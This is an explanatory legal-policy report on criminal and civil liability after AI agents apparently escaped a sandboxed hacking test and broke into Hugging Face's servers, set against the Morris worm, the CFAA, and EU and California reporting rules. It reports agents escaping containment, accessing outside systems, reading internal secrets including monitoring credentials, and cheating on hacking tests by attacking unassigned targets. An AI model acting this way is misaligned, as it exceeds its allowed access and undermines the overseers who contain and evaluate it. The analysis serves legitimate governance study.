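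AI developers have sought limits on liability on easier terms than reactor owners, who accept strict liability and buy insurance in return for theirs. In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would limit lawsuits over disasters if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a narrower exchange in which developers that obtained a safety certificate would be protected from claims over customers' misuse. They could therefore still face claims when an agent did harm that nobody had asked for.

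### When nobody knows whose agent it was

Each of these rules requires a defendant. Investigators traced the Hugging Face break-in partly through OpenAI's records, but the developer might have no such records of a model copy running on a stolen server.

The Future of Life Institute's bill would help victims when investigators can identify the model but not the person running it. A company that released a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by any copy or modified version within five years. After that, or if nobody could identify the model, victims would have no claim under this rule.

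Motor insurance offers a way to pay victims when nobody can trace the source of the harm. In the United Kingdom, insurers jointly fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by untraced drivers. The Price-Anderson Act also makes companies contribute to the cost of accidents they did not cause. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, perhaps in proportion to the computing power they use. The fund would pay victims without waiting for investigators to find the source, but a careless developer would pay no more than a careful one unless someone eventually traced the agent.

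## Does computer-crime law cover a break-in that nobody intended?

Hacking laws in the United States and Britain can punish people for damage they did not intend, but usually only if they meant to enter or interfere with a computer without permission. Prosecutors must show that the defendant had a guilty state of mind, but a victim can sometimes win compensation from a company that meant no harm. As of mid-October 2026, nobody faced criminal charges over that year's AI break-ins, and what appears to be the first lawsuit over them had been filed two weeks earlier.

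### A graduate student's worm

In the autumn of 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, wrote a worm to show how weak network security was. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, the worm could enter a computer through errors in two common programs, by guessing passwords, or through a feature that let users of one machine use another without a password. Morris wanted it to spread widely but use so little computing time that nobody would notice.

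Several copies on one computer would slow it down and reveal the worm. Morris therefore had the worm check each computer for an existing copy and move on if the computer reported one. But administrators could have protected their machines by making them always report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that report. An infected computer that was checked seventy times would take on about ten more copies, each of which would then check other computers. Morris had badly underestimated how many checks there would be.

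Robert Morris released the worm on 2 November 1988 from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to hide that it came from Cornell. When he saw how fast it was multiplying, he called a friend at Harvard, and they eventually sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres, and each site spent between $200 and more than $53,000 dealing with the worm. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* repeats the usual estimate that the worm infected 10% of the machines on the internet.

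A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and in May 1990 the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Within weeks of the worm's release, the Pentagon's research agency reacted by funding an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, which also coordinated the response to later outbreaks.

### Why Morris lost his appeal

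The Act punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the loss as well as the access. The appeals court disagreed, mainly because of how Congress had changed the wording. The 1984 version had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. In 1986 Congress replaced it with "intentionally", which it put only before the access.

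The court also looked at why Congress had made the change. Senators were worried about people who open someone else's files by accident, and they wanted to punish deliberate break-ins, not "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" ones. That concern does not apply to someone who breaks in on purpose, even if they cause more damage than they expected.

Morris also argued that he had only gone beyond the access he was allowed, since he had permission to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and to send email across the network. The court replied that he had used a hole in the email program to get into other people's computers, rather than using the program to send email.

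The same reasoning would apply to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Anyone can upload a dataset to Hugging Face, but OpenAI's agents uploaded one that made the servers disclose confidential information, according to a legal complaint described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). However, the Morris ruling helps OpenAI on intent. If prosecutors must prove intentional access, a program that escapes a laboratory by accident falls outside the offence.

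### Today's three damage offences

Congress has since rewritten the provision used against Morris. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, contains three offences.

| Offence | What the defendant must do deliberately | What prosecutors must prove about the damage | Usual maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| § 1030(a)(5)(A), intended damage | Send a program, code or command | The defendant intended it | 10 years |
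| § 1030(a)(5)(B), reckless damage | Access a computer without authorisation | The defendant was reckless | 5 years |
| § 1030(a)(5)(C), damage without fault | Access a computer without authorisation | It happened, and it caused a loss | 1 year |

The five-year and ten-year maximums apply only if the offence causes a listed harm, such as $5,000 of losses in a year, a physical injury, or damage to ten or more computers. Otherwise the maximum is one year. An offender who intends the damage can receive a life sentence if they knowingly or recklessly cause a death.

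"Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. Copying a file does not fit this definition very well, so prosecutors would normally charge a data thief with the separate offence of obtaining information through intentional, unauthorised access. "Loss" includes the cost of investigating the break-in and restoring the system.

If Morris released his worm today, prosecutors would probably charge him with reckless damage, because he knew extra copies could crash a computer and chose to allow some. But none of the three offences applies to someone who meant neither to get into another person's computer nor to damage it, however careless they were.

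### Recklessness in Britain and intent in the treaties

Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 originally required intent to cause harm. Since 2008 it has also covered people who are reckless about whether they will impair a computer, with a maximum sentence of ten years. An offence added in 2015 covers serious damage to, for example, the economy, the environment or human welfare, and can carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Both offences apply to people who cause an act to be done as well as those who do it themselves, so they could cover someone who works through an AI agent.

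In both cases, however, the defendant must know that the act is unauthorised. A British developer could be guilty if it sent an agent into a stranger's network and ignored the danger of a crash, but it would have a good defence if it wrongly believed the agent was in a sealed test. British law therefore has much the same gap as American law.

International law requires even less. The Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention, the main cybercrime treaty, only requires its parties to criminalise intentional unauthorised access and interference. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which governments signed in Hanoi in October 2025, also requires intent for these offences. It takes effect ninety days after the fortieth ratification. Both treaties set minimum standards, so a country may go further, as Britain has done.

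Extradition under the Budapest Convention generally requires that both countries treat the conduct as a crime. If one country alone made careless containment of AI a crime, a developer's managers might avoid extradition by staying in another country.

The Budapest Convention makes companies liable for poor supervision, but only when a person working under the company's authority commits the offence for its benefit. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face because no manager was paying attention, OpenAI could be liable under a law based on this rule. An AI agent is not a person, so the same lack of supervision over an agent would not make OpenAI liable under the rule.

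### Laws that define dangerous code

California's hacking law instead defines a "computer contaminant" as a set of instructions designed to modify, damage, destroy, record or transmit information in a computer without the owner's permission. It gives self-replicating viruses and worms as examples.

An expert can tell whether code meets the definition by examining it, without first finding out who released it or why. The same is true of the Cartagena Protocol's definition of a living modified organism. The malicious dataset that the agents sent to Hugging Face may well qualify. A general-purpose AI model can write code that does these things, but the model itself probably does not qualify, because its developer did not design it to do them.

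California's offence covers only people who introduce a contaminant "knowingly". The definition of a contaminant makes it easier to prove what kind of code entered the computer, but prosecutors must still prove what the defendant knew. California could have banned the release of self-copying code regardless of knowledge, much as British law makes it an offence to keep a tiger without a licence. It would then have needed exceptions for the many harmless programs that copy themselves, such as software that installs updates across an office network.

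### The worm that repaired computers

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Days later, another worm, Welchia, began entering computers through the same flaw. Welchia deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch for the flaw and restarted the computer. Its author also programmed it to remove itself in 2004.

Its search for new computers overloaded networks with traffic. It disrupted the US Navy's internal network and Air Canada's check-in system, and the State Department briefly lost the system it used to check visa applicants. Nobody has publicly identified the author.

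Whoever wrote Welchia would have had little defence under American law. The author meant the worm to enter other people's computers without permission, which is the only intent required for charges of reckless damage or damage without fault. A charge of intended damage would be harder to prove, because the author could say that the worm repaired computers. Prosecutors could reply that deleting a program and changing an operating system without the owner's consent impairs the system's integrity, even if the owner ends up better off. California's definition would fit Welchia exactly.

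This result is sensible because owners may have good reasons to delay a repair, for example that it would stop a hospital's scanner from working, and a worm's author cannot know them. Good intentions can still affect sentencing.

Welchia is the computer equivalent of a reversal drive, a second gene drive that biologists might release to overwrite a first. If AI systems ever spread from computer to computer, someone will be tempted to release a program to remove them. A private company that did this without the computer owners' consent would risk the same charges as Welchia's author. The government has more freedom, because the CFAA exempts lawfully authorised police and intelligence work. In 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to delete hackers' tools from hundreds of American computers whose owners had not removed them.

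### Who broke into Hugging Face?

The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and it counts companies as persons. Two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, a federal appeals court ruled on how the law applies to AI agents. The case concerned Perplexity, whose browser assistant can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon objected, and in March 2026 a judge barred the assistant from customers' Amazon accounts.

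The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, lifted the ban on 4 August. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The assistant worked through the user's computer and depended on the user's directions, although it also received instructions from Perplexity's servers (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th circuit reverses injunction and holds*, 2026).

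The judges limited their ruling to those facts and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. If other courts treat an agent as its user's tool, however, OpenAI will find it hard to deny that it was these agents' user. OpenAI chose the task, started the agents and ran the models on its own computers, and no customer had directed them.

The same ruling makes the next step, proving intent, harder for prosecutors. A tool has no intent that a court can recognise, and the law firm ZwillGen reads the ruling as meaning that an AI agent cannot form the intent the CFAA requires, although some commentators have argued that the intent to break in came from the agents themselves. The judges also relied on the rule that courts should interpret unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of ordinary people who use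 agents.

### Did anyone intend the break-in?

The software developer Voss (2026) concludes in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* that there is nobody to charge. Voss finds evidence of unauthorised access, stolen information and costly repairs, but the offence also requires intent, and that element is missing. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to leave the test or go near Hugging Face, and nobody at the company knew that Hugging Face was involved until it was over.

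Many lawyers agree that computer-crime law is hard to apply to a break-in that nobody intended. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told CyberScoop that he would not consider a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as it stands. Kiran Raj, another former Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies intended the attacks.

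Prosecutors might try to get around the lack of intent by citing the rule that a company normally answers for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, at least partly for its benefit. But according to Voss, the law professor Gabriel Weil thinks this rule is unavailable because models are not employees. Prosecutors might also point out that the law treats a person who orders a dog to attack someone as the attacker, but it does so only because that person wanted the attack.

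Wilful blindness is a more promising argument. American courts treat defendants as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July knowing that agents had taken over an internal software store, though it had closed the security holes it found. On the public evidence, this looks more like carelessness than deliberate avoidance, because a company that wanted to stay ignorant probably wouldn't have investigated. Internal messages could support a finding of wilful blindness if they showed that staff expected another escape and chose not to watch for it.

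If a developer discovers that its agent is inside a stranger's computer and lets it carry on, the access also becomes intentional from then on. OpenAI stopped the tests on the day it connected its agents with the attack. Unfortunately, making intent depend on discovery can penalise careful monitoring, because a developer that watches its agents closely is more likely to acquire guilty knowledge than one that barely looks. The doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, corrects this only when the developer already suspects something.

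Voss writes that Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts have always inferred or assigned intent to decide who should answer for an act. On this view, a court could attribute an AI system's conduct to the people behind it without treating the system as a person. That would be a reasonable basis for making those people pay compensation, but a much weaker one for sending them to prison, because it would punish them for an intent they did not have.

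Criminal cases about what software did on its own are rare. Voss found one in Switzerland, where artists gave a program $100 a week in bitcoin to buy random goods from illegal online markets. It bought ten ecstasy pills. The police held the program for three months, dropped the case and returned everything except the drugs.

### Was it reckless to lower the safeguards?

*AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), makes the best-developed case against OpenAI. It argues that a company may be guilty of reckless damage if it switches off a highly capable model's safeguards and leaves the model some connection to outside networks. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told the Associated Press that the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly.

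There is good evidence that OpenAI knew of some risk. In May 2026, researchers from OpenAI and other institutions published a paper on ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July. Voss points out that one OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, reached its target 210 times in the researchers' runs, but 90 of those successes did not count because it used a flaw other than the one assigned. OpenAI's normal safety filters blocked every attempt to exploit a flaw when the researchers turned them on. OpenAI therefore had evidence that its models looked for other ways in and that its filters could stop them, but it ran the July tests without those filters.

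OpenAI's defenders compare lowering the safeguards to removing a car's brakes for a crash test. A test of how well a model can hack is of little use if the model refuses to hack. OpenAI also had rules against such conduct and a sandbox meant to contain the agents. The comparison is a good defence of lowering the safeguards, but it assumes that the sandbox can contain the agents. OpenAI's decision to resume testing after agents had defeated part of its containment is harder to defend.

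Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He argues in Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026) that a company would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. American criminal law usually treats near-certainty as knowledge and requires less for recklessness, so OpenAI might count as reckless under the usual definition even if it didn't under Calo's.

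Calo expects later cases to be easier, because developers can no longer say that such an incident was hard to foresee. Elimu Kajunju, an AI-governance lawyer, told CyberScoop that only the first company to have such an incident could plausibly claim ignorance. By September, Google and Meta had also disclosed break-ins by their models. But a court would judge a company by what it knew when it ran the test. Anthropic, for example, learned only in July that its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

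Damage and loss would be comparatively easy to prove. The agents ran code on 41 servers, and Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and pay outside investigators. OpenAI could argue that the agents mostly read data and impaired nothing, but a server its owner can no longer trust has arguably lost its integrity.

Even so, the recklessness theory has a serious weakness, because the offence requires intentional access and recklessness matters only for the damage that follows. Cohen and colleagues rely on two cases, and in both the defendant meant to access the computers. In one, Porsche sent customers' cars a software update that allegedly caused damage nobody intended. The other was the Morris case. Neither shows that recklessness can replace intent to gain access.

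### How far does the Morris comparison go?

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI and how the case differs from the Morris worm, which "was also an experiment that escaped the lab."

But Morris released his worm on purpose, from a university he chose in order to hide his identity, and he meant it to enter computers where he had no account. He misjudged only how fast it would multiply. OpenAI, by contrast, meant its agents to stay inside the test and wrongly expected the sandbox to hold them.

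Suppose Morris had tested his worm on ten computers in a locked room, and one of them had a network cable he did not know about. The worm might have done the same damage, but on the court's reading of the Act he would have had a strong defence, because he would not have intended to access anyone else's computer. Under present law, that difference in intent would probably decide the case.

In other respects the two cases are more alike. Morris's program found its victims by itself, as OpenAI's agents found Hugging Face. Both programs broke into computers because their makers had set them to look for security flaws, and both makers had thought about the risk of losing control. The case of the UK's AI Security Institute falls between the two, since the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access but did not mean them to attack anyone.

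A developer deserves some credit for trying to contain its agents, but the CFAA gives the same credit for a flimsy sandbox as for a strong one, provided the developer sincerely believed it would work. British law on genetically modified organisms handles this better. It sets containment rules, which the CFAA does not, and breaking them is a crime even if nothing escapes.

Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring. Schneier suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) quotes a similar suggestion that the Justice Department might be keener to charge a Chinese developer than an American one. Techdirt's Mike Masnick adds that the lack of serious damage helps the American companies. A developer's nationality would affect how keen prosecutors were to bring a case, but they would still lack proof of intent.

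### Instructions to prosecutors

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. It specifically mentions people who use AI agents to do this.

Cohen and colleagues think the order increases the risk of prosecution for companies that test agents with reduced safeguards. It may, but a president cannot create a crime by executive order, so prosecutors must prove the same elements as before. The order's wording is also a much better fit for a criminal who uses an agent than for a developer that loses control of one.

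Officials have shown little interest in using computer-crime law against developers. The FBI's director wants to concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said only that the Justice Department will investigate anyone associated with AI who breaks criminal law. The Associated Press reported that the FBI had announced no investigation by 24 September. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that nobody had filed criminal charges by 13 October. Mills also reports an inquiry by California's attorney general.

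### A charity sues OpenAI

On 29 September 2026 a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in a California state court. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by a system outside its control.

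Hugging Face is not part of the case, although it has the most obvious claim. The CFAA lets a victim sue within two years, but the victim must prove one of the Act's offences, including the required intent. The Act also rules out claims for the negligent design of software, so Hugging Face could not use it to sue OpenAI for building a poor sandbox. It could sue for ordinary negligence, but American courts often reject such claims when the loss is purely financial.

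Hugging Face may not want to sue. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has said he believes there was no malicious intent, and OpenAI has since given the company special access to its models. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED there were "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction.

California's hacking law lets the owner of the computer or data sue, and LASST owned neither. It therefore relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws. To use that law, LASST must show that it lost money or property. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing officials and the public about the break-in instead of doing other work. In 2023 California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association, but said that work done to prepare for the lawsuit doesn't count. OpenAI will probably argue that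 LASST gave its briefings to prepare for this lawsuit.

LASST accuses OpenAI of knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing others to access them, taking data and introducing a computer contaminant. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's claim that OpenAI's employees or officers acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The restart on 7 July is probably the best evidence for this claim.

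A California law in force since January 2026 may help. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law applies only in civil cases and leaves other defences open. OpenAI can still argue that it did not know what the agents were doing, because that defence concerns the company's state of mind rather than the agents' autonomy.

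LASST wants court orders rather than damages. One would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. If the judge adopted this wording, the order would add little to existing law, because OpenAI's defence is that it did not know. LASST also asks for a ban on unfair business practices that threaten serious harm to the public. This ban could be more useful if the judge used it to set conditions for future tests.

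OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". As of the latest reports, in early October, the case was days old and the court had not ruled on any of these questions.

### A bill on AI agents

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed changing the CFAA itself. Their bill would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes the main provisions of what the senators call the AI Agent Accountability Act:

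- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
- A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it.
- The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

The rule for operators would change little for accidents, because it still requires knowledge. The rule for developers would close the gap that protects OpenAI, because prosecutors would no longer have to show that anyone meant to enter Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI knew that its agents could hack, since it was measuring how well they did it, so a trial would be about whether its precautions were reasonable.

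That is the right question, but a criminal jury would find it hard to answer today. Every leading developer now knows that its models can hack, so in practice a developer's guilt would depend entirely on what counts as "reasonable", and engineers have not yet agreed on what makes a sandbox reasonable. If Congress first had an agency write containment standards, developers would know what the law required.

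Prosecutors also have a history of using the CFAA too broadly. Voss recalls the case of Aaron Swartz, an activist who downloaded academic papers in bulk and faced charges with a combined maximum of 35 years in prison. Bailey doubts that an AI-specific rule would help, because laws of this kind are supposed to apply equally to all technologies. But a rule limited to autonomous agents would threaten journalists and security researchers less than a general crime of careless hacking would.

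The bill's prospects are uncertain. Hawley's wish for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The administration is divided, however. *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that liability was the best way to guarantee safety. The senators introduced the bill around 1 October. If Congress does not pass it before January 2027, it will lapse and they will have to reintroduce it.

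Even if it passed, prosecutors could not use it against OpenAI for what happened in July, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. The Philippines had the same problem after the ILOVEYOU worm spread around the world from Manila in May 2000. Its parliament passed a law against hacking within weeks, but prosecutors had to drop the charges against the main suspect because releasing a worm had not been a crime when the worm was released.

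## Which of these rules already appear in AI law?

AI law already contains versions of most of these older rules. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks and report serious incidents. California has a narrower reporting duty, and members of the US Congress have proposed an emergency stop. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, an early test of these rules, apparently fell outside the American reporting rules because it injured nobody. Lawyers disagree about whether the European rules cover a company's internal tests.

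A similar rule is not necessarily a borrowed one. Only AI companies' safety levels have a well-documented origin in one of the older systems.

| Older rule | Closest rule for AI | Borrowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before releasing a modified organism | Risk assessment under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 | Similar only |
| Biosafety levels in laboratories | AI companies' safety levels | Yes, in Anthropic's case |
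| Reports of nuclear accidents | Reports of serious AI incidents in the EU, California and New York | Similar only |
| A regulator's power to close a reactor | EU power to restrict or recall a model; proposed AI Kill Switch Act | Similar only |
| Warnings between governments | US-China channel for AI incidents | Similar only |

The AI Act is based mainly on the EU's safety rules for goods such as toys and machinery. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls it "product legislation" in an interview with Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. The Act's main concepts are placing a product on the market and putting it into service, which is largely why it has trouble with a model that escapes before anyone sells it.

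### Risk assessment without anyone's consent

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and includes calculations used in later retraining. Like the Cartagena Protocol's definition of a living modified organism, these thresholds depend mainly on how something was made, so a model with dangerous capabilities may fall below them if it was trained with fewer calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk based on its capabilities.

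The EU's AI Act requires providers of certain AI models to address large-scale risks, including loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The EU's code of practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists misalignment and self-replication among the possible causes, so European rules explicitly cover a kind of hazard familiar to specialists in gene drives and computer worms.

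A company that follows the code assesses these risks, decides whether they are acceptable and reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules. The AI Act lets the company release the model without waiting for the office's approval, whereas under the Cartagena Protocol the importing government decides whether to let an organism in.

California's SB 53 doesn't require consent either. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. But developers decide the detail of their frameworks, and a vague one contains few commitments they could violate. The Convention on Nuclear Safety also sets principles, but it leaves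 the detail to governments.

SB 53 does regulate how developers use models internally. A large developer's framework must cover the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight, and the company must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese business site, notes that Illinois goes further by naming development itself as a trigger for regulation, but that the main disclosure duties in these state laws still begin when a company deploys a model.

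### Safety levels modelled on biosafety levels

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2023 introduced AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels. Higher levels required stronger safeguards. Level 1 was for systems that posed no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities, and Level 3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act autonomously to a limited degree. Anthropic first applied Level 3 protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, mainly to stop thieves from taking the model's weights and users from getting help with weapons.

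OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tie safeguards to thresholds of ability. Their schemes resemble biosafety levels less closely and have names of their own.

Anthropic borrowed graded containment but not the institutions that oversee it. American laboratories with government funding need approval for gene-drive experiments from a committee that includes outsiders, while an AI company can write its own levels, decide which one applies and later change what they require. A biologist also usually knows which microbe they are handling and can look up the right level before starting work. An AI company often has to run a new model to find out what it can do, so it must choose the containment for those first tests before it knows how much they require.

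The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models came close to certain limits, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

The July tests also reversed the biosafety rule that the most dangerous work gets the strongest barriers. With some of the models' safeguards off, OpenAI had a reason to build a stronger sandbox than usual. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI had also disabled the monitoring meant to catch an agent acting outside its sandbox.

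### What a developer must report in Europe

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not consider filing a report an admission of wrongdoing. Debates in the nuclear reviews are confidential for a similar reason, since people disclose more when they risk less by doing so.

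The code of practice turns "undue delay" into deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Serious incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

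OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so the code would have required a first report by 25 July. Anthropic did not discover its January break-in until August, so the reporting period would not have started until then. The Cartagena Protocol's emergency notices have the same weakness.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not a May incident in which its agents reached RubyGems, a public software registry. Outside security researchers revealed the May incident in September and alleged that the agents had looked for a way to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report on the incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).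 OpenAI also had not reported an incident in which its agents turned a German-language website into a message board.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the phrase "serious incident" narrowly. The law allows this to some extent, because it doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be. The party with the most to lose from a report is the first to judge whether one is necessary, as under the convention on nuclear accidents. Radiation at least reveals a large nuclear accident, but independent researchers took four months to expose what happened at RubyGems.

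### Why California did not require a report

SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this leads to death or injury;
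- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage to property, from certain causes;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the first three do not apply. The fourth does not apply if the deception happens in an evaluation designed to bring it out, and KQED concludes that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

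That conclusion is probably right about the outcome, but the exclusion for tests may be narrower than it sounds. ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents also read 956 secrets stored inside the company, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert in June. California could argue that this went beyond the test, but it would still have to show that the agents deceived their developer and that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. The law's high threshold for harm therefore protects OpenAI at least as much as the exclusion does.

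State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered it strong but that more work was needed. The legislature had softened the bill after industry objections. Even if the law had applied, it would have required OpenAI to tell only the state, not the public.

*An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (John Bailey, 2026) found that the incident would not have triggered reporting requirements in California, Illinois or New York. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but its amended definition of an incident closely follows California's.

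The version that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have suited the events of July 2026 much better. It covered a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, the escape of a model's weights, and the critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face break-in arguably gave such evidence. Regulators can learn from near misses under such a rule, as they do in the nuclear industry, where operators must report significant incidents even if nobody was hurt.

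Excluding tests has a sensible purpose. Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it, and a regulator that received a report every time would learn little. But much of the known misbehaviour occurs in tests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it examined tried to cheat in its hacking tests, at rates between 8% and 14%. Attacking a system other than the assigned one was among the most common methods. A better exclusion would cover behaviour that stays inside the test, but not cases where an agent reaches someone else's computer.

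### Does the EU's research exemption cover internal tests?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act therefore "very clearly" does not cover development and testing. He thinks its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test, and that calling an escape "putting into service" would stretch the term. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the exchange.

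An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different reading, in which the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing but can enforce it if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares a model's escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison supports this reading of the Act, but it is not evidence that legislators took the rule from biosafety law.

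Under the official's interpretation, the duties would begin only after containment had failed, so they could not require anyone to build a better sandbox. The Commission gave Soares a broader interpretation that would require this. It said that a provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. The text gives this view some support, because it refers to risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use.

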